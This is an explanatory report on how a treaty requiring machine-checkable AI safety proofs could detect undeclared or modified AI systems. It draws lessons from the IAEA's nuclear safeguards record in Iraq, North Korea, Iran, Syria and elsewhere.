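# Detecting undeclared, unverified AI systems under a treaty that requires verified deployment

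## What would a treaty that requires safety proofs leave unchecked?

A safety proof is a machine-checkable mathematical argument that an AI system meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. Some researchers want a treaty that requires states to make such proofs a condition for deploying the most capable AI systems. Checking the proofs would cover only the systems that a state submits, so a state could submit sound proofs for all of those while running another system it never declared. Finding unverified systems, meaning those trained or run without the required proof, depends more on inspection than on mathematics.

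Most methods for finding such systems start from the hardware. Large AI models need two kinds of computing. In training, a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on a very large body of data. Inference is running the finished model, for one user or for millions. Both run on AI chips, processors built for these calculations, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia. Ten thousand chips that are each half as fast as an H100 count as 5,000 H100e.

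Inspectors could in principle track electricity, data or algorithms instead of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, considers all three but prefers chips, because electricity has too many other uses and data and algorithms take up very little space.

### What a safety proof contains

The fullest account of the idea is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that builds a guarantee from three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

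One of the paper's examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. Its specification requires the system to refuse sequences that could help someone make a pathogen and to accept harmless ones. The guarantee is that, for any given sequence, the risk of harmful use stays below a stated bound.

The paper's formal definition adds that the specification should encode how much risk a society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation, and that the world model should cover every future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification. Where the model cannot be exact, it should overestimate the range of possible effects.

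"Guarantee" is a loose word, and a treaty would have to define it more precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. They count levels 8 to 10 as strong. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a full formal proof is the case where that bound is zero. Safety proofs in the strict sense begin at about level 9, which would be enough for a treaty because a machine can check the proof even if no person can follow it. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that checking it can take a few hundred lines of human-written code. Two rival states would therefore need to agree on the checking program and the assumptions, but they would not have to trust each other's engineers.

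A safety proof's real-world guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose the specification covers *n* steps of the system's operation, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then a system that provably satisfies the specification relative to the model will satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 90 per cent if ε is one in ten thousand but about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, even though the proof is equally valid in both cases.

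### From proof to permit

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, the developer should have to show that a system is safe. They do not draft treaty terms, but a procedure can be sketched from their proposal. Each state would make a declaration, a report to the treaty body of its chips, data centres and AI systems. For each system above the threshold, the developer would submit the specification, the world model and the certificate. The treaty body would run the checker and, if the certificate passes, permit the deployment of that exact system. The permit might run for a fixed term, since they suggest deploying a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes again. They also suggest monitoring the system in operation for signs that the world model is inaccurate.

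The temptation to evade the proof requirement depends partly on cost. The paper describes a "safety tax", meaning that the more a safety measure costs, the stronger the incentive to ignore it. It expresses the hope that most of the cost of proofs falls once, on writing good specifications and scaling up the methods, so that proving each further system safe is cheap. That would make compliance more attractive, but it would do little to deter a state that wants a system because it does what the specification forbids, as a military programme might. No valid proof could exist for such a system, whatever the state spent.

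The paper also argues that certificates would help parties who distrust one another to cooperate. It draws a comparison with nuclear treaties, several of which states could ratify largely because each could verify that the others were not turning nuclear activities to military purposes. Nuclear inspectors check what a state has declared and also look for what it has left out. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement, helps with the second task by giving the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider information and access. The comparison holds for the first task, but a certificate does not help inspectors find what a state has left out.

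Part of the trouble is that "verified" has two different meanings. For Dalrymple and colleagues, the verifier is a technical component that examines one AI system, and its result holds relative to a model. For Baker and colleagues, the "Verifier" is a government body or third party that examines the conduct of a state or company and reaches a degree of confidence (they give 90 per cent as an example of what it might accept). Here, a *proven* system is one with a valid safety proof, and *treaty verification* means checking that states keep the treaty. Treaty verification could still be very poor in a world full of proven systems.

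### A model nobody submitted

Suppose a state declares one AI system, A. Its developers submit a world model W, a specification S and a certificate, and the checker accepts. The treaty body now knows that A satisfies S relative to W. Suppose engineers working for the same state also train a second system, B, and report it to nobody. The result about A still holds, because it does not involve B. The checker would have accepted the certificate whether or not B existed, so its acceptance gives inspectors no evidence about whether B exists.

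Stronger proofs do not help with this. The top level of the paper's scale for world models is a specification that holds in every possible world, so no world model is needed. A proof of that strength would guarantee A's behaviour even in a world that contains B, but it would not constrain B.

The unverified system B may also weaken the guarantee for the verified system A. The definition requires the world model W to cover A's environment wherever the specification depends on it, and that environment includes B. If the people who wrote W assumed that no comparable system was attacking A or manipulating its users, the guarantee no longer holds once that assumption is false. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the use of powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, and that designers should assume such shifts will happen. So a state that cared only about the safety of its own verified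 systems would still have a reason to worry about other people's unverified ones.

### Four ways to be outside the proofs

The most obvious case is a data centre that has enough AI chips to matter and that a state has not declared. The same chips could also be spread across many small, unremarkable sites under one owner's direction. Baker and colleagues count these chips as a single cluster if one entity controls them, which is sensible because a rule about buildings alone would miss them.

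Some chips in a declared data centre can spend part of their time on an unreported job, even when inspectors know the building and how many chips it holds. A system that a state has declared and proven safe can also change after it is certified. A certificate covers particular weights in a particular arrangement. Further training changes the weights, and removing a filter or a monitor changes the arrangement, so the old proof may not apply to the new system even if the name on the permit is the same.

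The standard terms in treaty verification are correctness, meaning that what a state declared is true, and completeness, meaning that it declared everything. A swapped model makes a declaration incorrect, while a hidden site, scattered chips or an unreported job makes it incomplete. Completeness is usually harder to establish, because an inspector can examine a declared item but isn't told where to look for an undeclared one.

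Baker and colleagues turn this into a framework adapted from one the IAEA uses. They divide the task into four subgoals, shown here beside the cases above.

| Subgoal | What inspectors must establish | Case it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared training and inference took place as declared | A running model that differs from the proven one |
| 1B | Declared systems have the properties the treaty requires | A declared system with no valid safety proof |
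| 2A | Declared data centres do no large-scale undeclared work | Undeclared work in a declared data centre |
| 2B | Nobody has undeclared AI chips in large numbers | Hidden data centres and scattered chips |

The four fit together because, if every declared large-scale use complies and there are no undeclared ones, then every large-scale use complies. Baker and colleagues had in mind rules based mostly on tests, such as measuring whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and they do not discuss safety proofs as a treaty condition. The framework still applies because, as they point out, much of the difficulty under any rule is finding out which models, data and code a state actually used.

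A safety proof addresses only row 1B. Detecting undeclared and unverified systems therefore falls under 2A and 2B, along with the part of 1A that concerns swapped models.

A state that means to cheat and understands the system will cheat where it is least likely to be caught, so the whole regime is roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors would catch a swapped model nine times in ten, undeclared work seven times in ten and a hidden data centre three times in ten, and that safety proofs settle 1B perfectly. The chance of catching a determined violator is then about three in ten, and better proofs would not raise it. Baker and colleagues call this a heuristic. It ignores the cost of each kind of violation, which may push a state towards a riskier option, and the possibility that a state combines several small violations into a large one. To allow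 for such combinations, they suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal at, say, half the threshold for the treaty as a whole.

The framework also leaves smaller uses of AI unchecked. It covers only "large-scale" uses, which the paper defines as thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. Checking smaller uses would require more precise methods and would intrude on ordinary computing, down to consumer hardware. The paper concedes that this leaves a gap, since it is unclear whether a frontier model has to run at scale to be dangerous. A small group running a copy of an advanced model could fall below the threshold, so this kind of inspection could not verify compliance with a treaty that required a proof for every such copy.

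States would still have to disclose a good deal. Under the framework, owners and users of large clusters report what they own and how they use it. The usage reports include model weights, training data and code, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues want technology that lets inspectors test this material without seeing or copying it. Lists of data centres are less sensitive, although an enemy could use them to choose targets, and Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They judge that states could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with relatively little preparation, but that the methods relying on chips and attached devices will probably remain possible to circumvent until research advances substantially.

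### Where things stood in December 2026

As far as the public record shows, no treaty of this kind existed in early December 2026, and no government had opened formal negotiations on one. The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, were holding more modest talks on AI.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of AI safety talks. President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but it produced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua announced both for the Chinese side in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's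 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), closely matches it but uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "super intelligence". The incident channel is useful after something has gone wrong and both sides want to discuss it, but it doesn't oblige either side to declare a data centre.

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped for a channel through which the US and China could notify each other of risks, and for an exchange of norms for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Shared testing norms would have been a small step towards a common specification. Bessent afterwards described a narrower agreement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, the two presidents agreed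 that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. The rule also concerns decisions inside a chain of command, where an outside inspector would have very little to look at.

*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, describes one week of AI diplomacy in September. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for common standards for testing models. Aguirre comes closer to demanding proof, calling for licensing that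 forces companies to guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems are controllable and safe. However, Aguirre asks each country to require this separately under its national law.

Pressure for international action on AI has come mainly from researchers and lawyers. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, urged international legal efforts to regulate AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argued that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) argues that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported on and independently audited. The case for safety proofs still rests largely on work by researchers such as Dalrymple and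 colleagues.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Until an agreement creates a treaty body and requires states to report to it, inspectors would have no declarations to check for omissions.

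## How do nuclear inspectors look for undeclared activities, and what have they found?

The IAEA's records, measurements and inspections are called safeguards. For about twenty years, the agency mainly used them to test whether states' declarations were correct and did little to test whether the declarations were complete. Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light in 1991, showed how much safeguards could miss, and most of inspectors' current work on undeclared activity began in the next six years.

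A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3 to 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a chemical process called reprocessing separates it from the used fuel. Either way, a state must handle material that inspectors can weigh and use plants that they can visit.

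### Accounting for what a state declares

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every member except five recognised nuclear-weapon states to put all its nuclear material under safeguards. That legally includes material the state hides, but Kerr and Nikitin explained in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (2017), a memorandum for the US Congress, that in practice the IAEA could inspect only what a government had declared.

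The core of the older system is bookkeeping. The model safeguards agreement, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints in its NPT briefing book, divides nuclear plants into areas where operators can measure everything that enters and leaves. The operator keeps a running book total for each area. Staff then measure the stock afresh, and inspectors check the result. The gap between the two figures is the "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

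MUF = (last measured stock + additions − removals) − stock measured now

Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships out 250 kg. Its records should show 1,050 kg. If the newly measured total is 1,046 kg, 4 kg are unaccounted for, and inspectors must judge whether measurement error could explain the difference.

This can catch a state that takes uranium out of a declared plant, but not one that mines other uranium and processes it somewhere else, because that uranium never enters the books and the difference stays at zero.

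The model agreement confined routine inspections to "strategic points" inside declared facilities. According to *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, a paper on the website of Australia's foreign ministry, its drafters accepted this limit because they assumed that most states lacked the means to build a separate, secret set of nuclear plants. They also assumed that such plants would be easy to notice. Some governments wanted the limit because they feared that inspectors would spy for foreign industry.

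### What Iraq hid, and how it came out

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and declared a research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors visited it twice a year. The facilities they saw took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), the agency's magazine. A former inspector interviewed by PNNL, a US government laboratory, recalled going under heavy escort to only two or three facilities.

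There were hints in press reports of nuclear smuggling and in Saddam Hussein's public statements about his nuclear ambitions. But according to CBRNe Central, a news site on weapons of mass destruction, the rules at the time allowed inspectors to assess a state using only declarations and their own inspections, so they could not consider press reports.

Intelligence agencies missed the programme for a different reason. Iraq was enriching uranium partly with calutrons, machines that use very large magnets to sort atoms by weight. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, agencies expected to detect any calutron project early because the machines are so big and use so much electricity, and neither Russia nor America believed that anyone would bother with a technique from the Second World War. Analysts who did not expect to find calutrons failed to recognise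 them, despite their size and power use. Inspectors who rely on the same features to find hidden data centres could make the same mistake.

The first proof that Iraq was enriching uranium came from the clothes of foreigners it had held hostage in 1990, some of them at sensitive sites. DFAT reports that analysts later found microscopic uranium particles on the clothes. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq than any safeguards agreement allowed, and the first team arrived in May 1991. In June, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots, another team photographed lorries leaving a military base with parts for calutrons, which are used to enrich uranium. By then Iraq had been working on enrichment for about nine years.

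Iraq hid major parts of its programme in places far from any declared site and with no visible link to one, so the old inspections would probably never have found them. It hid other parts at the declared site of Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter. A later writer in the IAEA's magazine blamed the whole community for not accepting that a verification system must look for deception. The practical conclusion was that inspectors needed more information about a country as a whole and the right to go beyond the strategic points.

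### North Korea and the inspection it refused

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992, before any new rules existed. The country then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion, in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant, and the plutonium in them did not match the declaration.

Inspectors can estimate when plutonium was separated from spent fuel. Plutonium usually contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes americium, so the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 shows how long ago a batch was separated. After *t* years the ratio is 2^(t/14.3) − 1, which is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. A single separation should give a single age, but the IAEA's results pointed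 to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had admitted.

The United States also supplied satellite photographs of two places that looked like undeclared stores of nuclear waste. Waste from reprocessing could have shown how much plutonium there really was. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, the only way under the older agreements for inspectors to go beyond declared sites. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT, according to The Washington Institute, a US think tank.

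In principle, a special inspection can go anywhere in a country. In a paper from about 2008, DFAT counted only one request for a special inspection over a suspected undeclared activity, the one concerning North Korea. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee its work, had discussed keeping such inspections for "rare occasions". According to DFAT, the longer the IAEA went without using the power, the more it looked like something for extreme emergencies, which made the IAEA less likely to use it.

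Inspectors did the same work in South Africa with the government's help. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, joined the NPT in July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement that September. In 1992 the IAEA's member states asked the agency to report on whether South Africa's first declaration was correct and complete. Inspectors could go through old operating records with the people who had kept them, whereas in North Korea they had access to neither the records nor the people. In a 2002 booklet, the IAEA said the South African work had given it operational experience that improved the whole safeguards system.

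### Inside the Additional Protocol

The IAEA and its member states started a reform effort in 1993, named Programme 93+2 because they meant to finish in two years. By 1995 they had agreed on measures that needed no new legal authority, including unannounced inspections and environmental sampling during ordinary inspections. A committee of the IAEA's Board negotiated the measures that did need new authority in 1996 and 1997. It put them in a separate agreement, the model Additional Protocol of May 1997, because reopening every existing safeguards agreement would have been slower.

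**Wider declarations.** Article 2 of the Additional Protocol makes a state report much more than its stocks of nuclear material. The state must describe its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is present, and every building on each nuclear site. It must also list its uranium mines and the places where it makes equipment such as parts for centrifuges (fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium), and report its nuclear plans for the next ten years. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol entering into force, and most updates are due by 15 May each year.

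Every quarter a state reports the specified nuclear equipment it has sold abroad, including what it was, how much and where the buyer means to use it. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm, and an importer that leaves something out risks being contradicted by the seller's report. This check doesn't cover equipment a state makes for itself, because no exporting state reports it.

Articles 4 to 6 give inspectors **complementary access** to places outside routine inspections. They may go to any place on a nuclear site, and to mines and other declared locations. They may also ask to take environmental samples at any location the IAEA names, even if the state has declared nothing there. The usual notice is 24 hours, but inspectors already on a site for an ordinary inspection can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

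The IAEA's powers are considerably limited. It may not seek to verify the wider declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It must give its reasons for requesting access in writing, and it must first let the state explain any inconsistency unless delay would defeat the purpose. Visits take place in working hours, and state officials may accompany the inspectors. At an undeclared location, inspectors start by taking samples, and they may make visual observations or use radiation detectors only if the samples do not settle the matter. A state that is "unable" to provide access can offer a neighbouring location or try to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

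Article 7 of the Additional Protocol lets a state ask for "managed access", meaning arrangements that protect commercial secrets, safety or knowledge that would help others build weapons. The state might cover a piece of equipment or agree on a route through a building, but the arrangements must not prevent inspectors from reaching a credible conclusion about undeclared activity there. This article comes closest to what an AI treaty would need, since inspecting a data centre full of model weights raises the same concern about exposing secrets, more acutely. However, the arrangements are settled case by case, so a state can stall by disputing the details.

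**Wide-area sampling.** Article 9 of the Protocol provides for sampling air, water, soil or vegetation at many points across a region to look for a facility whose location is unknown. The IAEA may not do this until its Board has approved the technique and its procedures, and there is no public record of that approval. The measure therefore apparently remains unavailable, although it is the only one in the Protocol that would not depend on someone first suggesting a location.

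Each Protocol binds only states that accept it. DFAT counted 89 in force around 2008, and Kerr and Nikitin counted 129 in 2017.

### How inspectors decide where to go

Access rights matter only after somebody has picked a location, which DFAT considers the crux of the debate over whether the Protocol is strong enough. Inspectors who know of a specific place have the means to go there, through a special inspection if necessary, but stronger access rights will not help them much if they don't know where to look. Some of the techniques below suggest locations, and others check those locations.

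Kerr and Nikitin describe swipe sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces during a visit and send the cloths to laboratories. Enrichment and fuel work shed tiny particles that settle on walls, floors and clothes. A particle of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about ten billion uranium atoms, enough for an instrument that counts atoms by weight to measure its enrichment. Inspectors can therefore learn that a now-empty room once held enriched uranium. The particle does not show who brought it, and the laboratory work takes time.

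Before 1991, inspectors had to ignore open sources such as news reports, scientific papers and trade data, but they now use them in every assessment. Commercial satellite images show construction, traffic and damage. Intelligence from other governments has been the most productive source and the most contested. A suspected state can say that its enemies forged the evidence, and the IAEA cannot always show that state what it has received.

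Starting in the 2000s, the IAEA combined these methods in what it calls the state-level approach. Older inspection plans followed fixed criteria for each type of facility, so two countries with the same reactor got similar inspections. Under the state-level approach, analysts map the plausible ways a particular country could get material for a bomb, including through undeclared plants, and plan inspections to cover them. Russia and some other states objected that this gave the agency's staff too much discretion and foreign intelligence too much weight.

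Each year, the IAEA may state that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use if the country has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity. This statement is called the "broader conclusion". The IAEA's 2002 booklet reported an early form of it for nine states in 2001, and by the early 2020s the number was more than 70. The conclusion is a judgement that a wide search turned up nothing suspicious. Unlike a safety proof, it comes with no stated probability of error.

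### The cases since 1997

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites, including a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors saw the plant in February 2003. Building the plant was arguably legal, since Iran's safeguards rules then required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But Iran had broken the rules in earlier work with uranium, and its secret centrifuge programme went back to 1985.

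Swipe samples were important in uncovering Iran's undeclared nuclear work. In 2003, inspectors noticed that a Tehran workshop where Iran had tested centrifuges had been extensively refitted, but they still found particles of enriched uranium there. Iran said that second-hand parts from abroad had arrived contaminated, and later comparison with Pakistani components supported this for most of the highly enriched particles. The samples had proved that Iran's declaration was incomplete, but they did not at first show what it had left out.

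Libya had been carrying out undeclared nuclear work since the early 1980s. The programme became public in December 2003, when the government announced that it was giving up its efforts to build weapons of mass destruction. British and American officials had been talking to Libya in secret since March, and in October the two countries' intelligence work led to the seizure of centrifuge parts from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network on a ship bound for Libya.

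South Korea's case most clearly shows the value of Article 2. Its Protocol took effect in February 2004, and the new duty to declare research made the government ask its own laboratories what they had done. While preparing its first declaration, the government reported that scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000, so inspectors did not have to uncover that work themselves. It also acknowledged an experiment in the early 1980s that had separated less than a gram of plutonium. The quantities had no military use, and the Board expressed concern but made no finding of non-compliance.

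In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, that had been under construction since around 2001. The following April US officials showed the IAEA photographs that they said were taken inside the building and showed a nearly finished reactor. By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building, but the inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed uranium. Syria then allowed no further visits, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. Syria had no Additional Protocol, and the IAEA did not ask for a special inspection.

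Iran told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, on 21 September 2009. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been watching it for years. Most Western officials believed that Iran had declared the site because it knew they had found it. Iran said the project began in 2007, but satellite images studied by the IAEA showed building work from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. To justify not reporting the plant earlier, Iran relied on the same 180-day rule as at Natanz. In 2007 it had dropped a newer rule that required it to report a plant as soon as it decided to build one. The IAEA held that Iran could not drop that rule on its own.

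In September 2018, Israel's prime minister told the UN General Assembly that Iran was keeping nuclear material in a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. Iran was applying the Protocol by then, so inspectors had a right to visit. They made complementary access visits to Turquzabad in 2019 and to two other undeclared places, Varamin and "Marivan", in 2020, and found man-made uranium particles at all three (IAEA, 2025).

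The 24-hour notice period made little difference in the 2020 cases. The IAEA asked Iran for access in January, Iran refused, and the visits went ahead only after an agreement on 26 August, according to Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation. Inspectors still found uranium after the seven-month delay. They did not sample a fourth place, Lavisan-Shian, because it had been cleared so extensively.

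The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (31 May 2025) gave the agency's overall judgement that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. According to The Jerusalem Post's account of the report, Iran then kept material or equipment from that programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. Their current location is unknown. Iran disputes the findings and has blamed the contamination on sabotage.

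The warehouse stood in Tehran for more than two and a half years under the Protocol, from January 2016 to September 2018, before there was any public sign that inspectors should look there. Inspectors were able to visit under the Protocol after a foreign government supplied the address.

### Iran since 2021

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the Protocol voluntarily until February 2006 and again from January 2016, under the nuclear deal it had made with six world powers. Iran stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left that deal. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) reports that Iran has since given no updated declarations and allowed no complementary access. It also reports that inspectors can no longer monitor the workshops where centrifuges are made and tested, so the agency does not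 know how many centrifuges Iran has. A state with an unknown number of spare centrifuges can equip a small undeclared plant, and DFAT had warned in general terms that such plants are very hard to detect because they take up so little space.

Ordinary safeguards at declared sites continued for four more years. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations because of its answers about undeclared sites. The Board had made a similar finding in September 2005 and referred Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, according to a news report carried by MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian outlet. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law.

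On 19 November 2025 the head of the IAEA (2025), Rafael Grossi, reported that inspectors had returned to Iran and visited many of the undamaged facilities. The next day the Board passed another resolution, and Iran said the inspection agreement it had signed with Grossi in Cairo in September was void. American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February 2026 and again halted verification. A memorandum on ending the war followed in June, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the IAEA chief expected inspections to go ahead. Since the February attacks, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September.

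The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement on behalf of four Western powers, describes how slowly the IAEA's Board acted on its finding of a breach by Iran. The agency's statute requires the Board to report a breach to the Security Council, but the Board put this off at successive meetings for over a year to leave room for diplomacy. It referred Iran in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

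The agency has also lost some of the knowledge it once had about Iran's declared material. Before the strikes, it estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Grossi has warned this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them, and that IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. By November 2026, inspectors had not checked it for 17 months. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they could no longer conclude even that Iran had diverted no declared material.

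A declaration adds very little to what inspectors know if they cannot find the site. In June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began. The plant is on the agency's list of 22 declared facilities, but the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Satellite images have given inspectors some of the information they were missing. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its more highly enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles carried.

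Iran argues that inspections cannot return to normal while the United States threatens to attack the sites. Its letter to the agency also complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and stressed that such information must stay confidential. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the Western powers accused Tehran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, again rejected the IAEA's demands at the end of the month. Even if one doubts Iran's motives, its concern is understandable, because attackers have now twice bombed sites that it had declared to inspectors.

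### Who found what

The table lists the eight cases in order of discovery. The times run from the start of the undeclared work, as far as is known, to when outsiders learned of it.

| Case | First clue | Time before it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Uranium particles on hostages' clothes | About 9 years |
| North Korea, 1992 | IAEA samples | About 3 years |
| Iran, Natanz, 2002 | Exile group | About 17 years for the centrifuge programme |
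| Libya, 2003 | Foreign intelligence, then the state itself | About 20 years |
| South Korea, 2004 | The state itself | 4 years (uranium), about 22 (plutonium) |
| Syria, Dair Alzour, 2007 | Foreign intelligence | About 6 years |
| Iran, Fordow, 2009 | Foreign intelligence | At least 3 years |
| Iran, Turquzabad, 2018 | Foreign intelligence | About 9 years |

Foreign intelligence gave the first clue in four of the eight cases. The IAEA's own measurements did so only in North Korea, where the samples came from a plant the state had opened to inspectors. Every case took at least about three years to come to light, which is slow if other states are to have time to act.

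These figures make inspectors look worse than they are. The long periods include early laboratory work that was far from producing a weapon. The table also leaves out programmes that governments never started because they expected inspectors to find them, which nobody can count. DFAT pointed out that the major violations between 1997 and about 2008 involved states without a Protocol in force. This could mean that the Protocol deters cheating, or equally that states with something to hide do not sign. Both are probably true, but eight cases are too few to separate the two effects.

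Inspectors did most of their work after the first clue. A government's accusation against a rival convinces few others, especially since American claims in 2003 about Iraqi weapons proved wrong. When an international agency finds uranium where a state had denied having any, other governments have evidence they can act on. After foreign allegations about Natanz, Dair Alzour and Turquzabad, inspectors took samples, and the accused states had to explain the results.

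### What does not carry over to AI

Inspectors can confirm undeclared nuclear work almost entirely because uranium and plutonium persist, stick to surfaces, and have isotopes that show how the material was processed. Computing leaves no comparable physical trace. A chip that has spent three months training an unverified system is materially the same as one that has spent them forecasting weather, and the electricity it used leaves the building as heat. The weights, training data and logs are real evidence, but they are files controlled by the people under inspection.

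Delay would therefore hinder AI inspectors much more than nuclear inspectors. Iran refused access to Varamin and "Marivan" for seven months, and the particles were still there afterwards. After a similar delay at a data centre, inspectors would find the chips but have no independent way to learn what they had done. According to DFAT, the negotiators of the Protocol thought 24 hours' notice was safe because a state could not clean up nuclear traces in that time. For computing, that reasoning applies only to the hardware. Ten thousand H100 chips in the usual servers of eight weigh more than 150 tonnes, too much to remove overnight. An AI inspectorate would have to catch undeclared work while it ran, or rely on tamper-resistant records made at the time.

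Finding undeclared AI chips would also be weaker evidence of forbidden use than finding highly enriched uranium. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has few peaceful uses, and the IAEA notes that Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT to have produced it. The same AI chips can serve a hospital or a forbidden military system. An undeclared stock of chips would break the duty to declare, but it would not by itself show that anyone had run an unverified system on them. Unlike enriched uranium, a model's weights can also be copied in minutes.

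The nuclear record also contains no evidence about the countries that matter most, the United States and China. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states. DFAT explains that such states may legally keep nuclear material outside safeguards, so their versions of the Protocol are not designed to reveal undeclared activities on their own soil. The IAEA has therefore never had to search either country for a hidden programme. Under an AI treaty, both would have to accept a kind of inspection that they have so far supported only for other countries.

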